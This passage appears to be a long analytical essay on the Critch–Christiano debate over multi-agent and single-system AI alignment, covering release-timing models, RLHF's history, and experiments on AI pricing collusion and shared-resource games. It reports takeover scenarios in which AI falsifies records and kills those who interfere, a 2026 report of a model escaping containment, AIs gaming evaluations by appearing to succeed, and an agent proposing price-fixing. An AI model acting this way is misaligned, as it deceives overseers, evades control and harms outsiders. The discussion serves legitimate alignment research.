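The loss may be even smaller. In the simplest model, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. The wealth of people who spend a little on living well then grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, so their share falls by less than a third.

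The result depends heavily on how much people save. Christiano notes that the world currently saves about 25% of its income. In the same model, a group that kept saving at that rate would become only ten times richer and keep about a thousandth of its original share. So the argument works if people, or the systems that invest for them, save nearly as much as the most ruthless companies. That should be possible once a comfortable life costs only a tiny part of their income, but it would be hard at the start of the boom. Taxes could help, because they usually move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. Christiano thinks competition is more likely to do harm through war or a scramble for resources in space, and that people should think about treaties that could prevent these.

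Critch agreed that supporting humanity takes few resources in the long run, but was more worried about the early years. For example, two countries might both have cultures that want to preserve human values. In one, a group starts to put efficient business ahead of those values, too gradually to alarm the leaders. That country pulls ahead, and the other copies it to keep up. Both countries end up under the influence of people who don't care whether humanity survives, even though no AI disobeys anyone.

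Christiano asked what gave the efficient group its advantage, if not a willingness to use misaligned AI. Critch pointed to Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all share the same values may coordinate better. The parts of each society that care only about production might cooperate across borders better than whole societies do. Christiano thought this didn't fit the story, because its companies compete. An American manufacturer that shared its know-how freely with a Chinese one would fall behind American rivals that charged for theirs.

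Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that agreements are easier to reach about simple aims such as production than about complicated ones such as human values. The second claim is plausible for human values in general but less convincing for survival, which is also a simple aim and one that nearly everyone shares.

### Whether governments would stop it

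Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. Bargaining is easiest among a few parties, and a few countries have most of the relevant power. In 2021 the US economy was more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan, and China's was more than $14 trillion. AI and computer chips were even more concentrated. These countries have regulated companies and invaded small states over matters much less serious than human extinction. Leaders will learn that they and everyone else are about to die if their AI advisers are aligned well enough not to lie about it.

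Shulman thinks this makes the problem more like avoiding nuclear war, where leaders' own lives are at stake, than like dealing with climate change. He expects that most of the risk, by a large majority, would be removed by having AI with roughly human abilities that tries to help its users and doesn't lie to them. Without such AI, competition is dangerous mainly because it pushes people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom.

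Shulman grants that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thinks they probably wouldn't. The situation could also change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. That possibility deserves some weight in 2026, because anyone can download models that are only months behind the best, though a small firm or country that does so still lacks a superpower's computers and army.

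Critch answered with probabilities. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out against its will, and at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. Both were lower than three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments more willing to regulate. (By 2024 Critch's estimates of extinction from AI were far higher.)

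Another commenter offered Shulman a version of the flash war in which the AI systems are loyal. The leaders of two countries hand military decisions to systems that they mistakenly think are good at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith. A crisis sets the threats off, and events move too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to such incompetent systems, and expected powerful AI to forecast the danger accurately. The commenter replied that leaders might assume that a system that outperforms them in many fields also outperforms them in bargaining. Finding out that it doesn't might require the research on cooperation that Shulman doubts is useful.

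The hair-trigger threat is a harder case for the single-system view than the production web is. Christiano's definition of intent alignment doesn't cover honest mistakes, and such a threat could be an honest mistake on a very large scale.

### Asking aligned systems to work out cooperation

Kosoy tried to reconstruct the best argument for Critch's side. If making a system better aligned always makes it somewhat less capable, companies that can't cooperate will keep giving up alignment to stay competitive, while companies with cooperative AI can agree not to. Cooperative AI also benefits its owners, so once researchers know how to build it, companies will want to use it.

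Kosoy thinks this argument has merit but leaves out a shortcut. If every owner has an aligned system, the owners can ask those systems to design cooperative successors. An uncooperative system has a reason to change even if it thinks the others probably won't. To use invented numbers, if it loses 1 unit by becoming able to cooperate and would gain 100 from mutual cooperation, it should change as long as the chance that the others do the same is above 1%. Kosoy wants more research on this, but finds it plausible that cooperation reduces to "just" solving single/single alignment.

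Critch agrees that an extremely well-aligned system might change itself to fit into society because its users need it to, but he doesn't want to rely on that. He would rather build systems that fit in from the start. He thinks this is necessary to bring existential risk down to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

The shortcut also requires a period in which people already have systems good enough to do this research but don't yet depend on the results. Shulman expects smart aligned systems to be able to do research on multi-agent learning themselves, but says the more important coordination problems come earlier, among the people developing AI. If so, people will have to handle those problems before they have aligned systems to help.

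Other reasons to put alignment first don't depend on the shortcut. Kosoy remarks that if single systems are imperfectly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Teaching them to cooperate before they are aligned could make it easier for them to work together against people, a danger Critch also recognises. Kosoy accepts that a world with many systems creates technical problems of its own, such as how aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI already in use. Ideally, alignment would not reduce capability at all. Kosoy suspects this is impossible, in which case aligned systems would need a substantial head start.

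### A similar decline with misaligned machines

Christiano was writing failure stories before ARCHES. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one route to disaster in which society gets much better at pursuing things it can measure, such as profit, than things it can't, such as understanding or wellbeing. In April 2021, after reading about the production web, Christiano published a longer story with many of the same elements.

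In this story, AI runs factories, investment funds and armies. People can no longer judge its designs, so they judge the results, such as whether money arrives in their accounts. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it are still reassuring.

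Each failure leads to a sensible correction. Developers penalise systems for anything people later discover to be a fraud. They add cameras, audit the auditors and write treaties. This works for years, and people are healthier and happier than ever. Some are frightened, but any country that stopped while others continued would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, replace the records with ones that always show good news, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

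In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains why people might lose track of such a world. The AI systems are fast and numerous, and each has seen far more data about its own field than any person has. Today, people often have to understand a field well before they can use AI in it, but AI could take over that task too.

When asked which machines in the 2021 story were misaligned, Christiano said all of them were. The adviser can easily predict that its client will be angry about the Ponzi scheme. The systems that are supposed to warn people learn to frighten or comfort them on request, whereas an aligned system would explain honestly what was happening. The story doesn't depend on helpful machines interfering with one another. Christiano acknowledges that people could also have avoided the disaster by making deals in time, or with wiser institutions or a competent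 world government. He also considers the story pessimistic about how hard alignment is.

This suggests a more positive reason to work on alignment first. One commenter thought the outcomes in Critch's stories could be avoided through constant vigilance, with people closely overseeing imperfect systems and keeping competition under control. In Christiano's story people try this, and it fails because they depend on AI to tell them what is happening. If the city council can only find out what the grocers' agents are doing by asking another AI system, it can't enforce any agreement unless that system is honest.

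A mild form of the fault already exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a fairly general tendency in AI systems to try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. The cause seems to be a jumble of habits that worked in training, and Redwood Research doesn't think it amounts to deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal. Recent experience makes some people optimistic, because they think companies can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. That may well be right about failures people notice. In Christiano's story, corrections work while people can see the problems, but the machines eventually learn to cause only problems that nobody can see.

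### Three possible outcomes

Kosoy distinguishes the ability to align one system with one user from the ability to align all AI systems together with society. In this scheme, the priority depends on estimates of which ability keeps pace with AI's growing capability.

- Outcome A: neither does. Powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing people value.
- Outcome B: only single-system alignment does. A small minority gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war.
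- Outcome C: both do, and the future is good for everyone.

A small calculation makes the choice clearer. Give outcome A a value of 0, outcome C a value of 1, and outcome B a value b somewhere between them. Let p be the chance that single-system alignment keeps pace, and q the chance that alignment with society also keeps pace if it does. The expected value of the future is then p × (q + (1 − q) × b). The last two columns show how much this value rises for each unit increase in p or q, using invented estimates:

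| p | q | b | Gain from raising p | Gain from raising q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If outcome B is at least half as good as outcome C, raising p is always worth at least as much as raising q. If B is as bad as A, it is best to raise the lower of the two. The third row resembles Critch's position, since the production web ends in extinction even when companies have every reason to make their systems obey. The fourth row is closer to the view of someone who doubts that researchers will solve alignment but trusts institutions to cope if they do.

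Christiano's view doesn't quite fit the fourth row. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100% of its value. If most of the expected loss comes from complete failures, p is about 80% to 90%. With b at 0, alignment would then come first only if q were even higher. So Christiano's priority also depends on outcome B not being so bad, or on p being easier to raise. Christiano thinks single-system alignment is the easiest place to make progress, whereas the table is based on the assumption that an extra percentage point takes the same work on either side.

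Kosoy says the estimates that matter include cost and how much one kind of progress depends on the other. If researchers can't make progress on aligning AI with society until they reach some milestone with single systems, they should start with single systems even if q is low. Kosoy wasn't convinced that aligning AI with society should be the main focus, but wanted more detailed arguments about these estimates.

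Christiano also questioned whether technical research could prevent outcome B. If one group gets far ahead, it isn't clear why that group would use a method for sharing power. Kosoy answered that much depends on how the power of AI grows with spending. If a huge investment buys one dominant system, that system must be democratic by design, or access to it must be very tightly controlled. If there are several powerful systems, they have to be good at coordinating. If AI is cheap enough for everyone to have some, companies and governments can still buy more of it until nobody else matters. Kosoy thinks the only way to prevent this may be for the state to regulate access to AI as strictly as it regulates violence. Researchers could help design such rules, but politicians would have to adopt them.

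### Where the next researcher should go

Critch's practical argument was that technology companies will work hard to make their systems do what the companies want, so an additional researcher who cares about extinction can do more good on more neglected problems. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying.

Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment in 2021, so each made a large difference. A field can't grow quickly without people who already know it, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problems just in time. Companies may also be satisfied too easily, because they can sell a system that appears to do a good job, pleases the board and passes every audit that people can understand. The systems in Christiano's story do all three. The first point has weakened more than the last, because companies now employ many people to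 work on alignment. The last point also fits Redwood Research's description of current AI.

Critch said he had never wanted Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. He was thinking of people who would otherwise make AI more capable, and he wanted more of them to think about many principals and many systems than about alignment. Christiano took both of Critch's posts as advice to junior researchers about what to work on, and hoped the public disagreement would help them decide.

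Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, found Critch's and Christiano's stories very similar and both reasonably plausible. Each story requires failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Shah's best guess was that, all else being equal, additional technical research does more good on intent alignment. But Shah thought this difference mattered much less than which subject a particular person finds more interesting, and Critch emphatically agreed.

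Critch and Christiano also moved closer to agreement. Critch said the problem was "failing to cooperate on alignment", not cooperation itself, and that cooperating on alignment takes skill at both. Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about how progress in alignment affects when companies release their systems. They doubted they could settle this in a comment thread, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential.

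## Whether better alignment brings safety or only earlier release

Critch and Christiano left open how progress in alignment affects release dates. The question goes back to the most disputed claim in the 2020 ranking, where Critch wrote that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety" because they lead companies to release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties about AI. He compared this worry to one he had in 2011, when a talk by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng led him to think that deep learning would take off and create a need for a lot of alignment work. In 2020 he expected alignment itself to take off and create a need for "AI civility", which many alignment researchers thought redundant or premature.

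The claim is milder than it sounds. When Christiano questioned a similar claim about robustness research, Critch replied that he thought only that such work did little directly for humanity's long-term fate. He still recommended it as something to learn from, and he wasn't asking anyone to fear it for bringing powerful AI closer. Even the mild version holds only if companies choose their release dates in a particular way.

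### Two release rules

Christiano suspected Critch of assuming that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a certain level. On that assumption, better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Critch said this was more or less his assumption, and that progress "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time." Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. In his example, a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total, so it will accept a slower system if it is more reliable.

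Suppose North, the grocery company, is building an agent to run its warehouses. In this invented example, the agent's reliability starts at 50 points and rises by 1 a month, while its speed starts at 20 and rises by 2 a month, so both reach 80 after 30 months. Under Critch's rule, North releases the agent when its reliability reaches 80. Under Christiano's, North releases it when reliability and speed add up to 160. Both rules lead to release in month 30.

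Now suppose researchers publish an alignment method at the start that adds 12 points to the agent's reliability.

- Under Critch's rule, reliability reaches 80 in month 18. The agent comes out a year earlier and is no more reliable than before.
- Under Christiano's rule, the total reaches 160 in month 26, with a reliability of 88 and a speed of 72. The agent comes out four months earlier and is 8 points more reliable.

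The two rules are really ends of a scale. Critch didn't say that companies ignore everything except reliability, only that it is "a strongly dominant factor" and that treating it as the only one is roughly correct. North could count a point of reliability as worth several points of speed. If the required total is adjusted so that North would still have released the old agent in month 30, the new method has these effects:

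| Worth of a point of reliability | Month of release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point of speed | 26 | 88 |
| 4 points of speed | 22 | 84 |
| 10 points of speed | 20 | 82 |
| Speed doesn't count | 18 | 80 |

In this example, each point the method adds becomes either a point of extra reliability or a month's earlier release. The split also depends on how fast the agent's other qualities improve. If its speed had stopped rising, Christiano's rule would give the same result as Critch's, because North could reach its total only by waiting for reliability to improve. Other abilities of AI systems have been improving quickly, which favours Christiano's result.

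The rules also leave out faults that a company can't see, because North can only act on the reliability it measures. If a method removes faults that North's tests miss, it doesn't bring the release forward under either rule, so it is a clear gain. A method that only teaches the agent to pass the tests brings the release forward without making anyone safer. Critch's argument is therefore strongest against research that improves what customers notice and weakest against research on hidden faults.

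### What else a better method changes

The commenter Nisan wanted more discussion of Critch's claim and was willing to believe it if products that pass a company's internal review and don't immediately provoke lawsuits would be aligned well enough not to end the world. Nisan doubted that they would be. If North's agent needs a reliability of 95 to be safe, releasing it at 80 is dangerous whether it happens in month 18 or month 30, so the important thing is to get North to aim for higher reliability.

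According to Critch's own theory of how research makes governance demands look reasonable, better methods could help with that. Nisan expected companies to release systems with slipshod alignment, and thought good methods would strengthen the demand that they not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. In the example, if the city council sees that the new method works and requires a reliability of 92, North releases its agent in month 30 as before, and all 12 points go into reliability. If the council requires 90, North releases it in month 28.

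This objection is difficult for Critch, who values interpretability and fairness research partly for this effect. He could answer that companies will adopt alignment methods without pressure, since they need them to sell products. That is true up to the level of alignment customers insist on, but Nisan's point is about alignment beyond that level.

Nisan's other objection was that systems serving several people, such as the contract-drafting agent, may first need dependable single-system alignment. The objection applies under either release rule, but the rule affects how much time is left. Under Critch's rule, researchers have 18 months with the new method instead of 30 months without it. If they can't build the contract agent without the method, they are better off with the shorter period. Diplomats negotiating a treaty don't need the method, so they just lose a year. Nisan concluded that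 both kinds of alignment will take special effort, because the free market might not supply either.

### The case of human feedback

The best historical test of this question is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF grew out of preference learning, which Critch scored 1 out of 10 in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

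In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 against the charge that it had mainly sped up commercial AI. He guessed that his work there on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the hundred people who sped up AI the most, though not one of the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought RLHF wasn't very important for profits at the time, because companies could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers. He thought it was valuable because researchers can do little to study the harder problems of alignment until they have put the basic solutions into practice.

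Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

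They compared two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and the second with full RLHF, in which a separate model learns to predict what reviewers will like and scores the answers. Christiano called the difference between them real but modest. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because both models learned from human ratings, and other participants pointed out that the later one may also have had better data.

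Habryka thought Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was a better comparison. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF, and Habryka considered the result economically unviable. If both are right, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and a failure.

The two came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and thought it might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general intelligence. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by that factor gives three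 to ten weeks. All of these numbers are guesses, but even the highest is far less than the year that North's agent gained under Critch's rule.

A critic in the same discussion argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. He also argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

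That last argument bears on Critch's treaties. A week's delay is worth little when few people use it to prepare, as Christiano thought was the case in 2018. By 2026 the time was worth more. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

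The episode partly fits both rules about release decisions. Habryka said that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things. If so, unreliability was delaying the product and RLHF removed the obstacle, much as Critch would predict. Christiano said the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker, which means that companies were also waiting for qualities other than reliability. Sydney fits Christiano's rule better. If every company had waited for ChatGPT's level of reliability, Microsoft would not have released Sydney when it did, so it evidently saw some value in being early.

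### Written thresholds and the pauses of 2026

Developers' written policies now come close to Critch's rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, forbids the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The evaluation group METR found capability thresholds in the safety policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). But OpenAI's "sufficiently" is not a numerical standard. An internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. A rule like this could hide many trade-offs between reliability and speed.

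OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra and was slowing it down. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Astra was on the market by September 11. Critch's rule predicts that a system will wait for its safeguards and be released within days of their completion, so better methods would probably have led to an earlier release.

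The pauses in training are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It admitted that its research had suffered "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as running them.

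On September 20 another model, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing training until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

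Both rules predict that a company will slow down after bad news. Suppose an incident shows that North's original agent is 12 points less reliable than everyone believed. Under Critch's rule, North waits an extra 12 months and releases the agent with a reliability of 80. Under Christiano's, it waits only four extra months and releases the agent with a reliability of 72, because higher speed makes up for the lower reliability. So OpenAI's pause doesn't show which rule it followed. It would help to know whether, when work resumed, its models were as reliable as it had previously required.

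OpenAI says it raised its requirements and now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This fits neither rule, since Critch's required level stays fixed and Christiano's company accepts less reliability after a setback. OpenAI's requirement looks more like one that rises as models become more powerful. Under such a rule, better alignment lets a company release stronger systems, and people are safer only if the required level rises at least as fast as the damage a failure could do.

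OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the model had escaped. The company had already blocked the gap in two places, and the training already penalised such escapes, but it started again with more alignment work. That suggests OpenAI will spend time on alignment beyond repairing the immediate fault, although it may have restarted only because the run fell below a fixed standard.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival companies, which is the clearest sign that speed matters. A company that released its systems strictly by its own fixed standard of reliability wouldn't need its rivals to slow down, so competition probably affects how much reliability OpenAI is willing to wait for.

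Companies also release models with known faults. Systems already in use, for example, have the tendency Redwood Research describes of trying to appear to have done well. This shows that companies don't require a model to be free of such faults before they release it, but it doesn't show whether the level of alignment they require is fixed.

Some evidence supports Nisan's point about demands. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company's practices match new rules in California and the European Union, including on loss of control. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. Other companies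 can less easily call a requirement impossible when a leading developer asks for it. But OpenAI cited the break-in as a reason for stronger standards, so incidents may have done more than better methods to create the demand.

### Data that could separate the rules

An outside evaluator could run the same alignment tests on every model a company releases and record when the company adopts each new method. Under Critch's rule, the time between releases shrinks while scores at release stay about the same, whereas under Christiano's the time shrinks and the scores rise. The tests would need to include faults the company doesn't check for, and the results could be misleading if models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

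Internal records would be more informative. If they gave the score a company required, the date a model reached it and the release date, they would show whether the company lowered the requirement when a rival was about to launch. Another test is what a company does when monitoring becomes more efficient. If OpenAI could do the same monitoring with 10% of its resources instead of 20%, Critch's rule implies that it would use everything it saved to work faster, while Christiano's implies that it would use some of it for more monitoring.

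## Whether well-aligned systems add up to a safe whole

Anyone with access to a few language models can run experiments on whether systems that each serve their own principal well can still produce a bad result together. Critch thinks they can, while Christiano thinks most of the danger comes from systems that fail the people they work for.

An experiment bears on this disagreement only if each agent served its own principal faithfully and the result was still bad, either for the principals as a group or for other people. If some agents had failed their principals, both sides would have expected trouble.

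Serving faithfully has to mean more than obeying. If North, the grocery company, tells its delivery agent to cut costs and the agent stops servicing the brakes, the agent has obeyed, but North would be appalled. A reasonable test is whether the principal would object if they knew everything the agent did.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. That afternoon, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the level of a share index) to hedge against a fall in the shares it held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

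Selling under a rule like this can trigger more selling. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast trading programs buy those 900 and pass them to one another ten times, they add 9,000 to the trading volume, so the algorithm sells another 810. The American regulators who investigated the crash concluded that fast traders had passed contracts back and forth this way.

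Share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, according to the official report, quoted by TraderPlanet. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* reports that the Dow Jones dropped 998.5 points, or about 9%, but closed only 322.86 points down. Futures prices stopped falling when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and began to recover when trading resumed. The exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices.

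Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the agencies that investigated, valued the sale at over $4 billion and concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*).

The crash only partly passes the test. The fast trading programs mostly did what their owners wanted. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, but a firm with $4 billion of contracts to sell presumably also wants a decent price, and a human broker would probably have slowed down. One better agent might therefore have prevented the crash. The recovery is better evidence for Critch, because the pause worked by changing a market rule, without improving any of the programs.

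### Sellers that avoid a price war

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms each delegated pricing to a separate agent running OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate, and nobody told them their rival was a machine.

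Fish and colleagues ran this market 42 times, 21 with each of two versions of the instructions, for 300 rounds per run. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. One version mentioned that a seller who charges less than its rival usually sells more. The other only repeated the importance of profit, and led to higher prices than the first and profits close to those of a monopoly. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

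The notes that agents wrote to themselves between rounds hint at the cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

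In the basic version of the paper's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price. According to the paper's demand formula, if both firms moved from the competitive price to the monopoly price, together they would gain about 23 units of money per round, while their customers would lose about 39. The customers' loss includes both the higher prices and the purchases they would no longer make.

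This passes the test because each agent did what its firm asked, and few firms would object to higher profits. The customers bear the loss, and none of them is a principal in the experiment, so the harm is an externality. It is also the opposite of a bargaining failure, because the two firms cooperate very well without communicating. Critch feared that multi-agent learning would encourage this sort of cooperation.

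In the night vans example, cooperation like this can last if North and South meet every day, because each has to consider what the other will do next. North earns 3 a day as long as both companies deliver only by day. It could earn 4 once by going out at night, but if South then did the same forever, North would earn only 2 a day from then on. Let *d* be how much a day's profit counts compared with the same profit a day earlier. Keeping to daytime is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to North and breaking the arrangement is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping to it is at least as good if *d* is one half or more.

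Patient agents could therefore solve the grocers' bargaining failure without a contract, and the street's residents would be able to sleep. The same patience would also let the agents keep strawberry prices high, so whether outsiders gain from cooperation between agents depends on what the agents cooperate on.

### How many sellers, and how alike

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to holding each agent fixed while changing the number of agents. Its sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, and most were instructed to care about long-run profit.

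| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |

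In the first four rows only the number of sellers changes, and the overcharge falls from 36% to 3% as sellers are added. Nobody could predict this by testing one agent alone, which supports Critch's general point that the behaviour of a group isn't a property of its members. But the fall is the opposite of what we would expect on a simple version of the argument, in which more systems mean more danger.

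Economists have long had an explanation for that drop. Suppose the cheapest seller gets every customer. If *n* sellers all charge the same high price, each gets 1/*n* of the profit. A seller that charges slightly less gets nearly all the profit once, but nothing afterward if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping the high price is therefore worthwhile only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for two sellers and four fifths for five.

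Variety among sellers mostly helps customers too. Sellers with different time horizons or different data find it harder to keep prices up. A difference in model size hardly matters, because the larger model leads and the smaller one follows. Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when firms used different pricing algorithms, so the two studies don't fully agree about variety. If variety protects customers, the dominance of a few leading models is a danger to them, much as shared flaws are a danger in the calculation about a million operations.

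Keppo and colleagues also found, in tests with GPT-5-mini, that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. This supports Christiano's side, since an owner who doesn't want to overcharge people can tell the agents not to collude. But customers still have a problem, because the owner has no reason to give that instruction.

Small details of how a company uses its agent can matter as much as its instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller takes all the customers and ordinary learning algorithms usually end up charging little more than cost. They compared two ways of using a language model:

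- The agent sets a price every round after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. Two such agents could keep prices high.
- The agent reads a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and decides how likely it should be to charge each price until the next summary. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices.

An agent that set a price every round sometimes kept its price high when paired with one that worked from summaries, while the second agent regularly charged a little less. Both prices could stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't audit such agents by examining only the model and its instructions.

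In a better-known case, the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), it later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Proposing prices to a rival is a crime in many countries, so a real owner might well have objected, which makes it doubtful that the agent was faithful. The agents in the two-firm market are better evidence because they never proposed prices to each other.

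These experiments are all about money, and competition authorities already deal with human sellers who do the same thing. The experiments show that faithful agents can harm outsiders, which Christiano never denied, but not that governments would let the harm grow until it threatened anyone's survival.

### A shared lake

Pricing agents benefit from their behavior, but in the production web scenario the systems' owners die too. That scenario is closer to a game in which everyone loses if everyone takes too much.

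*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource. The agents play fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a pasture or factory owners who pollute. They alternate between taking from the resource and discussing what to do.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tons. Five agents can then catch 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more. If four take 10 and the fifth takes 30, only 60 tons are left for the next month, and the most they can catch without shrinking the stock further drops to 6 tons each.

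A group that empties the lake has failed to bargain, but the reason may be that its agents didn't foresee the result. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish agent has to hold back if it cares about its long-term catch, so an agent that helps to ruin the lake in the first month may not see what will happen. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) raises this possibility and describes a remedy, telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock shrinks. If this reminder is enough to save the lake, the agents lacked foresight, and better single agents would have avoided the collapse. A collapse among agents that understand the consequences would be much better evidence for Critch's view.

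In a newer variant, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery can propose and vote on their own rules, and the software carries out the result. Self-government raised the survival of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity.

Both sides can use this result. The rules helped even though the agents were unchanged, as Critch would expect. But the agents wrote the rules themselves, which is a small step towards Kosoy's idea that people could ask their AI systems to work out how to cooperate. The failure under scarcity is little evidence for or against either view, because in the harshest version the lake can't feed all five agents, so no agreement about the catch could have saved everyone.

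### Agents that trade for people

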